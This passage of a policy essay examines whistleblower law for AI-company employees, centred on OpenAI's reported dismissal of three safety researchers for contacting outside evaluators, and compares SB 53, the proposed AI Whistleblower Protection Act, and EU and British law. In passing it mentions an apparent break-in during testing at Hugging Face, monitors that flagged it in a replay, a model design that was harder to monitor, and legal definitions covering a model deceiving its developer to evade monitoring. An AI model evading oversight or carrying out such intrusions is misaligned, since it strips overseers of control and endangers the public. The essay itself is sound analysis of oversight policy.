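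Opening a phone can also expose other people, because the phone may contain conversations with a lawyer, a journalist or a colleague who has confided something. Psst has the same weakness because it moves longer conversations to Signal. Third Opinion leaves no contact in a messaging app, but saved login details would expose the user just as surely. An insider who expects a search would do better with a channel that leaves nothing on the device she carries to work.

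### The security case

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its model designs. Astra's technique improved performance, so a rival that learned how it worked could spend less to catch up. Safety would suffer if the rival also released a model that was harder to monitor. The three researchers accept part of this argument when they complain that the article damaged their work.

A security team mostly sees behavior, so it also cannot judge people by their motives. A safety researcher asking a trusted expert for advice and a spy selling a design may both send self-deleting messages to someone outside the company. Insider espionage is a real concern for a company in OpenAI's position. Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a Saudi national, an engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly bugging a room in which executives held sensitive meetings. The allegation has no reported connection with the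 three researchers, but it helps explain why the company might have been less willing than usual to accept an innocent explanation for secret messages.

OpenAI was answering questions from Congress about the Hugging Face incident and had reason to want a record of what its staff told outsiders about it, which self-deleting messages do not leave. Safety researchers also depend on their colleagues' trust for access to sensitive meetings, as Joshua Achiam argued in 2024.

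These are strong reasons to have rules and to investigate a leak, but they do less to justify how OpenAI handled the dismissals. OpenAI could have kept Astra's design secret and still told the three researchers in writing which rules they had broken and let an independent reviewer examine the evidence.

### Contracted evaluators as recipients

METR meets most of the 2024 letter's criteria for an independent organization. It has technical expertise, it is outside the company, and in this case OpenAI had invited it in. But the company sets the terms under which an invited evaluator receives information. OpenAI treats unauthorized disclosure as misconduct and decides which disclosures are authorized.

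That distinction may be workable in an ordinary document review because someone can approve each file. An investigation also involves calls, follow-up questions and hints about where to look. Suppose METR asks the employee assigned to help it whether METR has seen all the relevant logs. "Yes" might be false, "no" might disclose unapproved information, and "ask my manager" would reveal that there is something to ask about. The company can decide afterwards that any response was wrong.

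The contact person also has no anonymity. If only one person speaks to METR regularly, the company will suspect that person first, even when a colleague was the source. A broad request for records would do little to reduce that suspicion.

Greenblatt's position at Redwood Research makes it harder to say who counts as an authorized outsider. According to a September letter from the office of Congressman Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, OpenAI had itself referred Congress to assessments of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood. This suggests that OpenAI accepted Redwood as a recipient of at least some information about the incident. That did not entitle Redwood's researchers to hear about Astra's design, but the two subjects overlap because both involve how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and an employee discussing one could easily stray into the other.

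Staff who were unsure what they could share already had reason to hold back from outside reviewers, and the dismissals give them more reason to do so. Wang wrote that staff who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use the case to end its work with METR or narrow what auditors can see, and they ask the company to explain how staff may work with outside organizations. Their claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is plausible, but it comes from people who had just lost their jobs, and nobody has measured the effect.

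Clear rules would protect the company as well. It could forbid staff to describe model designs to an evaluator but allow them to answer any question about a test, its monitoring or its results. It could also promise not to ask the evaluator to identify its sources. Without that promise, even a longer list of permitted subjects would leave employees at risk whenever a conversation strayed beyond it.

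Another solution is to make evaluators less dependent on what individual employees tell them. On 12 September Sam Altman called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. The three describe this as a public commitment, but in the words Koch quotes, Altman approves of the idea without promising to do it. An evaluator that could read the logs itself would not need an employee to risk mentioning them. The company also could not easily tell whether a question came from an informant or from the logs, though it could still withdraw the access.

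### The White House accord

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. One of its four commitments is that companies will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed METR's contact two days after the signing, which Koch and his co-authors, who all campaign for whistleblowers, describe as ironic.

The companies' auditor commitment, as described, does not appear to give employees any right to speak to the auditor, to do so in private, or to keep their jobs afterwards. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce them in court.

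A right to speak to the auditor would be most useful when an employee thinks her managers have misled the auditor. A company that controls every conversation with the auditor can stop her from correcting what the managers said. The auditor may then certify a monitoring system that its operators know is inadequate, and investors or officials may trust the system more than they would have without an audit.

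### Congress and the California lawsuit

On 29 October, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they sent eleven sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted the company to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed.

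The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a label that fits awkwardly with the researchers' own defense. Whistleblowers usually argue that they were right to disclose something their employer had forbidden them to disclose, whereas Korbak and Balesni argue that OpenAI had allowed what they did. If they did not report danger or wrongdoing, a statute that protects such reports may not cover them, however unfairly OpenAI treated them.

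Two other OpenAI employees fit the label better. The lawmakers, citing the New York Times, say that these employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This is close to the monitoring example, except that the employees told their own managers. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. The replay suggests that the two employees had identified an important gap, though it does not prove that the monitors would have stopped the break-in.

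An outside evaluator might have understood their warning and pressed the company about it. By the time METR arrived, the break-in had already happened.

It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI met the 13 November deadline. Congressman Greg Casar had sent his first letter about the incident on 10 August, and OpenAI answered three weeks later. That reply relied on a conference talk, a blog post and other published material, and did not mention the two employees' warnings. On 2 September Casar's office announced that he considered the answer inadequate and wanted more information by 15 September. Even a punctual reply in November might therefore have revealed little. The signatories belonged to the House minority and could not issue a subpoena on their own.

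In September, before the dismissals, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, which announced a request for records about the break-in and raised concerns about steps OpenAI had reportedly taken to limit independent accountability.

California has more legal power over OpenAI than legislators writing a letter. On 16 November the state sued the company, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards. The brief first report of the suit, ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), does not mention the three researchers, and no link between the suit and their dismissals has been established. The state might still ask for records of the earlier warnings about monitoring, since they bear on whether OpenAI knew that its safeguards were weak.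 It would have a harder time justifying a request for records of the dismissals unless it could show that the dismissals were also related to those safeguards.

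## Whom American law lets AI employees tell

American law forbids retaliation for a disclosure only if the right person reports the right kind of problem to the right recipient. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers might have met the first two conditions. But METR, the evaluator that Korbak dealt with, does not qualify as a recipient under California's AI law or the main bill in Congress.

### What SB 53 protects

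California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

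The whistleblower chapter protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies.

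A covered employee has protection if she has reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- A catastrophic risk makes the company's work "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
- The company has violated SB 53's rules on transparency.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

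These limits exclude some obvious dangers. LawAI criticized an early draft for not covering a model that helps terrorists build and use conventional explosives, and the final wording doesn't cover it either. The definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however much damage they do.

Employees may find it easier to report a violation than a danger. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The framework must address risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Any employee, covered or not, can report a breach of these rules to a government agency under California's older general whistleblower statute.

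SB 53 partly covers Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, in which a company releases a model that can carry out cyberattacks and misstates its test results. An employee could not report the model itself as a catastrophic risk, because the likely damage is only tens of millions of dollars and a user directs the attacks. She could report the misstatement, though the company might invoke SB 53's defense for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

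### Who may receive a report under SB 53

California's new AI law lets a covered employee tell the Attorney General, "a federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) finds it unclear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It seems to mean California's, since the law also requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature every year. The list does not include non-profits, evaluators or journalists, even when the danger is imminent.

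Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI criticize SB 53 for failing to guarantee confidentiality to people who report outside the company. The Attorney General's existing hotline, which covered employees may use, partly fills this gap. His office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests.

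The Attorney General may be unable to do much with a report, even if the employee follows the law exactly. The Institute for Law & AI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous practice is legal.

### The anonymous process and the remedies

Large developers must offer covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Under the codified text published by FindLaw, the company must update the reporting employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

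The process gets concerns to the board, as proposed in the 2024 letter, but it does not include an independent organization or any way for the sender to check her anonymity. The law also does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify her. If only covered employees can use the process, the group of possible senders is small from the start. At a company where 60 of 1,000 employees are covered, this restriction raises the chance of guessing the sender without reading the report from 0.1 percent to 1.7 percent.

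Under SB 53, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal process, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who sincerely but unreasonably fears a catastrophe can therefore submit a report as the law intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires her.

SB 53 divides the burden of proof the same way as AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law. The employee has to show only that her report contributed to her punishment, while the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This rule matters when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company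 accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under SB 53, someone in her position would have to prove only that her objections played a part in the dismissal, not that the accusation was a pretext. But most child-safety concerns would not count as catastrophic risks under SB 53.

The court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing one would make other employees afraid to speak up. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees.

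Other remedies are less certain. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or damages and does not stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the state's existing labor remedies apply, but the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

### The dispute over the September amendments

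Days before passing SB 53, the legislature narrowed the group of people it covers. Earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited coverage to employees with the specified safety responsibilities.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that removing contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections meant that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, were not covered. The law requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it does not protect an evaluator who finds that the disclosure is false.

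The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, supported the broader draft but criticized the narrower result. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough. That exaggerates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof, but the employee still has to estimate the harm from something that has never happened.

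The San Francisco Public Press goes further and concludes that, apart from predicted catastrophes, most safety problems qualify only after someone has been hurt. This seems to confuse two definitions. Most critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but that term determines which employees the chapter covers, and the dangers those employees may report are future ones. Not every change narrowed the law. A mid-2025 version had required a risk of more than 100 deaths, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

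Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrowing. He argued that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly, and he took seriously the companies' wish to protect their trade secrets and avoid being drawn into disputes. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted a clearer standard. They argued that existing law protects reports of illegal acts, which companies can recognize, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. They also objected to a special rule for one industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI, one advantage of the restriction is that the people it covers are probably the best able to judge the risks.

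The business groups have a point that a company should be able to tell which reports it may not punish. But for decades Congress has protected federal employees who report dangers, without requiring them to identify a crime. The trade-secret argument is weaker because SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and people inside the company, so covering contractors would not have let them give secrets to a rival or a newspaper.

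### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley and five colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a broader bill, S. 1792, in May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role in safety. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology
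- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Courts applying the same standard to federal employees have not required a looming catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A model that helps terrorists make conventional explosives would probably qualify if its developer ignored the danger. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harms would not qualify.

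The bill protects reports about a company's failure to respond to a danger, so it may not cover reports of the danger itself. For example, a researcher might tell her manager about an alarming test result on the day she finds it, before the company has had a chance to respond. A court might read the bill generously enough to protect her, but Congress could avoid the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

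Permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. An employee could also tell her supervisor or a colleague with authority to address the problem. If her employer punished her, she would have the following route to a remedy:

1. She files a complaint with the Department of Labor, which applies AIR21's procedures and burdens of proof.
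2. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case.
3. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

The bill allows an employee to sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after she learned the key facts. But she must first complain to the Department of Labor, and AIR21's procedure gives her only 90 days to do so. If she spends a year looking for a lawyer before complaining, she might be unable to use the longer deadline.

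A researcher who earned $300,000 a year and won her job back after eighteen months would have lost $450,000 in pay, so she would receive $900,000 plus interest. The bill does not specify whether lost shares count as pay. Shares in an AI company can be worth far more than a salary, so the answer might decide whether an employee could afford to speak.

No contract could waive the rights the bill gives employees, and an employer could not make an employee go through arbitration before using them. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not stop a former employee from warning Congress, but it could still forbid her to warn an evaluator, because the bill gives her no right to do that. Bullock and Arnold read the bill as probably excluding disclosures to the media and watchdog groups. They think this limit is sensible because it keeps companies' technical secrets away from competitors.

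In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes extending the bill to cover companies' violations of their own safety rules, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. SB 53 already does something similar for large developers' published frameworks. Unlike the SEC's program, the federal bill offers whistleblowers no financial awards.

### Where the federal proposals stand

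S. 1792 was still a proposal on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues surveyed the federal measures. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced a companion bill in the House. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, though an amendment must be adopted to become part of the bill.

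They also say the defense amendment extended coverage to contractors, although S. 1792 already covered them when it was introduced. The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan proposal, has its own whistleblower protections. It was still a draft in August, and Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill stronger.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe that a practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law also covers contractors and that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough.

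New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The version the legislature first passed had its own whistleblower provisions for employees and contractors, but New York will instead rely on its general law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The RAISE Act still helps whistleblowers indirectly, because an employee who knows that her company concealed an incident can point to a specific violation.

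Illinois's general law protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger, as LawAI explains. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's newer AI framework as inspired by SB 53. The Illinois framework, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit brings in outsiders with technical knowledge, but requiring one does not by itself protect an employee who tells the auditor more than her company wanted.

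### What federal preemption could remove

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides, or preempts, it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI. Obernolte, who co-sponsored the House whistleblower bill, was the main force behind that provision, according to Bullock and Arnold.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the federal Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI rules and threatened to withhold funding for internet access from states that kept them. The order did not repeal any state law. A court would have to strike the laws down, or Congress would have to preempt them.

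If Congress preempted only state laws written for AI, California's employees could lose SB 53's whistleblower chapter and some of their protection under the state's general whistleblower statute. The general statute would probably survive, because it applies to every industry, but it protects only reports of violations. Without SB 53's transparency rules, a company that broke its own safety framework might not be breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might not be protected. Workers in New York and Illinois would be better off, because their states' general whistleblower laws protect reports of dangers even without an AI law.

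Congress could avoid this by exempting whistleblower provisions and the duties they help enforce, or by passing S. 1792's protections at the same time. S. 1792 itself has no clause that displaces state law. Replacing SB 53 with S. 1792 would be an improvement for an employee worried about a danger that might kill ten people.

Secrecy terms in federal contracts could also limit SB 53. The law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A company testing a model for the Pentagon might argue that its contract forbids staff to tell California's Attorney General about the tests.

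### The employee who tells an evaluator

None of the laws in the table clearly protects the employee in the monitoring example, who takes her concern to a non-profit evaluator.

| Law | Government | Manager | Lawyer | Non-profit | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney General and federal authorities | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
| California's general statute (violations only) | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
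| S. 1792 (proposed) | Yes, including Congress | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
| Federal trade-secret immunity (suspected violations only) | Yes, in confidence | Not addressed | Yes, in confidence | Not listed; perhaps if it only relays the report to an official | No |

She can still consult her own lawyer under attorney-client privilege, but the anti-retaliation provisions do not list lawyers as recipients.

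If she told the Attorney General instead, her protection under SB 53 would depend on her job and on what the company had promised. If the company's published framework committed it to monitoring such tests, she could report a violation whatever her role. If the framework was vague, she would have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. S. 1792 would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

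An employee who reports to the Attorney General could lose her protection by also seeking an expert opinion from the evaluator. The company could claim that it dismissed her for the unauthorized disclosure to the evaluator. Even if she showed that her report to the Attorney General contributed to the dismissal, the company would win by clearly proving that it would have dismissed her for the other disclosure alone. A strict policy that it had enforced against others would be good evidence of that.

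The evaluator's own staff are no better protected. SB 53 does not cover them, and S. 1792 would cover independent contractors only if the AI company paid them for their work. An evaluator that refused payment to preserve its independence might therefore leave its staff without the bill's protection.

### How the laws apply to the dismissed researchers

If California law governed their contracts, Korbak, Balesni and Wang could probably argue that they were covered employees under SB 53, since all three worked on assessing or reducing risks from advanced models. But the statute does not protect Korbak's communications with METR or any the researchers had with Greenblatt at Redwood Research.

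They would have a better claim if they had warned their managers that Astra's reduced monitorability created a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI was breaking its published framework. SB 53 protects such internal warnings. They would then have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissals. The public accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them concern contact with outsiders and, in Wang's case, an executive's email.

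S. 1792 would set a lower danger threshold, but METR would still not be a permitted recipient. The bill would also protect people who assist an investigation by Congress or a government agency. OpenAI later referred members of Congress to METR's findings, so Korbak might argue that he had helped a congressional inquiry. That argument would be weak, because METR was working at OpenAI's request.

The researchers might do better under California's common law, the rules judges have made through their decisions. It lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and Luskin argues it gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. LawAI cautions that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether such a claim will succeed.

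The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in fit the statutes much better, since they told people with authority inside the company. SB 53 also lists a cyberattack by a model acting on its own as one of its dangers, although the employees would have needed reason to fear at least a billion dollars in damage or more than fifty casualties. S. 1792 would not have required them to meet that threshold.

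### Ways to protect a report to a non-profit

Congress could include non-profits by adding them to S. 1792's list of recipients. The ban on retaliation, the double back pay and the bar on waivers all depend on that list, so they would then cover employees who report to non-profits. But the bill protects only a "lawful act", and giving trade secrets to a non-profit may be unlawful. The law would also have to define which non-profits qualified and what they could do with the information.

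An official list of approved evaluators would be the simplest definition. Employees could check it before speaking, and companies would get the clear rule that the business groups wanted. But whoever controlled the list would choose the industry's critics. An administration friendly to AI companies could approve only evaluators that the companies liked, or remove one after an embarrassing report.

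Lawmakers could reduce this risk by dividing the choice among several bodies, publishing the criteria and letting rejected groups appeal to a court. SB 53 already divides appointments this way for the consortium that would plan a public computing project. A state official, the Speaker of the Assembly and a Senate committee would each choose some of its 14 members. Even a fair list would favor established evaluators, which often depend on the companies for access to their models.

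A more modest change would keep the government as the recipient of reports and let it consult evaluators in confidence. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to send employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention outside experts. Adding them would give the government technical help without exposing the employee to a claim that she had told the wrong person. The change would be less useful to employees who distrust officials, and none of the early respondents to AIWI's survey were confident that the government would understand or act on a report.

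The law could require any evaluator that receives reports directly to keep them confidential. The evaluator would be allowed to use the information only to assess the danger and alert officials, and would face penalties for disclosing it to anyone else. This would address much of LawAI's concern that a broad whistleblower law would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its employees, because the hiring company would not be a permitted recipient.

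A small evaluator holding reports about several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, and a duty of confidence would not stop them from breaking in. Security standards would help, and so would a rule against sending model weights or training methods, which an employee rarely needs in order to show that monitoring was switched off. Government recipients face the same risk. The business groups that opposed SB 53 warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that companies would have to send to California's Office of Emergency Services.

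The number of recipients also matters. Suppose each of five approved evaluators has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. If an employee sends her report to one of them, the chance that it leaks is 2 percent. If all five hold a copy, it is almost 10 percent:

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

A duty of confidence would also stop an evaluator from publishing, which is one of the few ways a non-profit can put pressure on a company. The evaluator would need at least the right to take an ignored warning to a regulator or Congress.

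Lawmakers could instead protect disclosures to non-profits only after official channels had failed. This resembles the 2024 letter's fourth principle and would keep most secrets within the company or the government. Companies would object that any impatient employee could claim that those channels had failed. Employees would worry that they couldn't show it, since an agency may investigate for months without telling them anything.

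Fixed deadlines would make failure easier to prove. SB 53 already requires monthly updates on anonymous internal reports, so a law could let the employee approach an evaluator after the company misses two updates. Two months is too long if the company plans to release the model next week, so the rule would need an exception for imminent danger. An employee who has to report internally first may also reveal her identity before she reaches the recipient she trusts.

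Congress could also extend the federal trade-secret immunity. It now covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers about suspected violations of law, and it could be widened to cover disclosures to approved evaluators and disclosures about serious dangers that break no law. This would make it harder for a company to sue the employee or claim that her disclosure was unlawful. It would not stop the company from firing her, and her non-disclosure agreement might still apply, so the change would have to be combined with S. 1792's bans on retaliation and waivers.

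Immunity for disclosures to any self-described safety group would be dangerous, because a foreign government or a competitor could set one up. Limiting immunity to disclosures to approved evaluators would prevent this, but would again raise the problem of who approves them. If the law kept its present conditions, that the disclosure be confidential and solely for reporting or investigating a problem, it would not protect an employee who sold secrets while claiming a safety concern.

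If the law provided an approved list, a duty of confidence and wider immunity, the employee in the monitoring example could tell an evaluator about the unmonitored weekend and would have a claim if the company dismissed her for it. She would still be wise to leave out the model's design, because the company might have a case against her for taking secrets that the evaluator did not need.

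## Whom European and British law let employees tell

Unlike SB 53 and the federal AI whistleblower bill, European and British law can protect an employee who reports a concern to a newspaper or a non-profit. But she has to meet conditions that do not apply to reports made to her employer or a regulator.

### The EU's order of recipients

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law, so an employee's exact rights depend on her country. The directive covers breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection and the security of information systems (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019). A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its letter. The employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it. Contractors' staff,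 shareholders, former employees and job applicants have the same protection.

The directive recognizes three kinds of recipient:

1. **The employer.** A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the employee what it is doing about it within another three months.
2. **A competent authority**, meaning a public body that the state has chosen to receive reports. It also has seven days to acknowledge a report, and then three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
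3. **The public**, under stated conditions.

Employees can go straight to an authority and keep their full protection, though governments must encourage them to try the internal channel first if it could solve the problem without a risk of retaliation.

An employee can normally go public only after she has told an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, so her employer's silence alone is not enough. If she reports internally first and then to an authority, she may have to wait more than six months, or more than nine if the authority takes the longer period. If she goes directly to the authority, the wait is about three or six months.

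She can skip the wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She can also skip it if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

### The shield against secrecy claims

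An employee who follows these rules does not break her non-disclosure agreement if she reasonably believed that she had to reveal the information to expose the breach. On the same condition, she is protected from lawsuits over trade secrets, defamation and copyright. The American immunity covers only trade secrets. The European and British protection does not excuse a separate crime, such as breaking into a computer to get the evidence, or override the rules on classified information.

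If an employee loses her job after making a report, she has to prove that she made the report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. No contract can waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not remove them.

### A non-profit as helper, contractor or recipient

Member states must give whistleblowers access to free, independent advice. They can assign this work to a public authority or an information center, which a non-profit could run.

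The directive also protects "facilitators", people who help a whistleblower report in a work-related context and whose help should be confidential. A colleague who helps write the report clearly qualifies. An adviser at an outside charity may not, because the definition of a work-related context refers to people who could suffer retaliation through their work. An organization cannot be a facilitator, but the directive separately protects organizations connected with the whistleblower through work. Because retaliation includes ending a contract early, an evaluator might have a claim if an AI company canceled its contract because the evaluator's contact at the company had reported a breach to an authority.

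The evaluator's staff can also be whistleblowers. Unlike SB 53, the directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and lets them report breaches they discover at an organization they deal with.

Employees have weaker protection when they tell non-profits. The directive's preamble lists civil-society organizations, along with the media, as recipients of public disclosures, so a court would probably apply the conditions for going public to an employee who told an evaluator, even in confidence. She might argue that a private conversation makes nothing public, but that argument could leave her with no protection, because the directive doesn't protect a disclosure that fits none of its three categories.

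The one way around this is for a company to have a third party run its internal channel, which the law allows. If an AI developer appointed an evaluator to do so, telling the evaluator would count as telling the employer. The employee could report to an expert and be fully protected, but the company would choose the expert and could replace it.

### Reports under the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). This took effect on 2 August 2026. In July the EU had postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but the date for Article 87 did not change (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

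The postponement matters little to staff of the leading developers because the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

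### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. It is open to anyone professionally connected with a developer of general-purpose AI or with another AI company that the office supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that whistleblowers can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox. The page has no figures on how many people have used the channel.

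The EU AI Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the sender within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). It promises a response on the substance within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff receive all reports, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not neutral, and it concedes that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

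The web address published by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, shows that the tool runs on Integrity Line, the platform that OpenAI and Meta use for their hotlines. Unlike reports to those hotlines, reports made through the tool go to a regulator.

That regulator has powers that no non-profit has. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) allows its officials to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff when the developer of an AI system also built the underlying model. The office can also appoint independent experts, so a non-profit evaluator could examine a company's evidence on the office's behalf, and the employee would not have to risk telling the evaluator anything. The Commission also has a panel of 60 independent scientists, which partly answers the complaint that governments cannot understand a technical report.

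A non-profit can also complain to the AI Office in its own name, but through a separate tool that does not accept anonymous complaints. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) notes that this tool does not cover complaints about the duties specific to general-purpose models. An evaluator could use it to complain about a chatbot but not about a developer's failure to assess a model's risks.

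### Britain's tiers

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and has kept its own system, which is part of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Workers can report a crime or a breach of a legal obligation. They can also report a danger to anyone's health or safety, including in another country, even if nobody has broken a law. They must reasonably believe that their information tends to show one of these things and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

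Every protected disclosure has to pass that basic test. The law then adds conditions that depend on the recipient:

| Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Employer | None |
| Legal adviser | She tells the adviser in the course of obtaining legal advice |
| Prescribed person | She reasonably believes that the matter is within the recipient's remit and that her information is substantially true |
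| Anyone else | She reasonably believes it is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, meets one of three preconditions, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances |
| Anyone else, for an exceptionally serious failure | The same, except that the seriousness of the failure replaces the three preconditions |

A prescribed person is usually a regulator that the government has listed as a recipient. The three preconditions for telling anyone else are alternatives:

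- She reasonably believes her employer will punish her if she tells it or a prescribed person.
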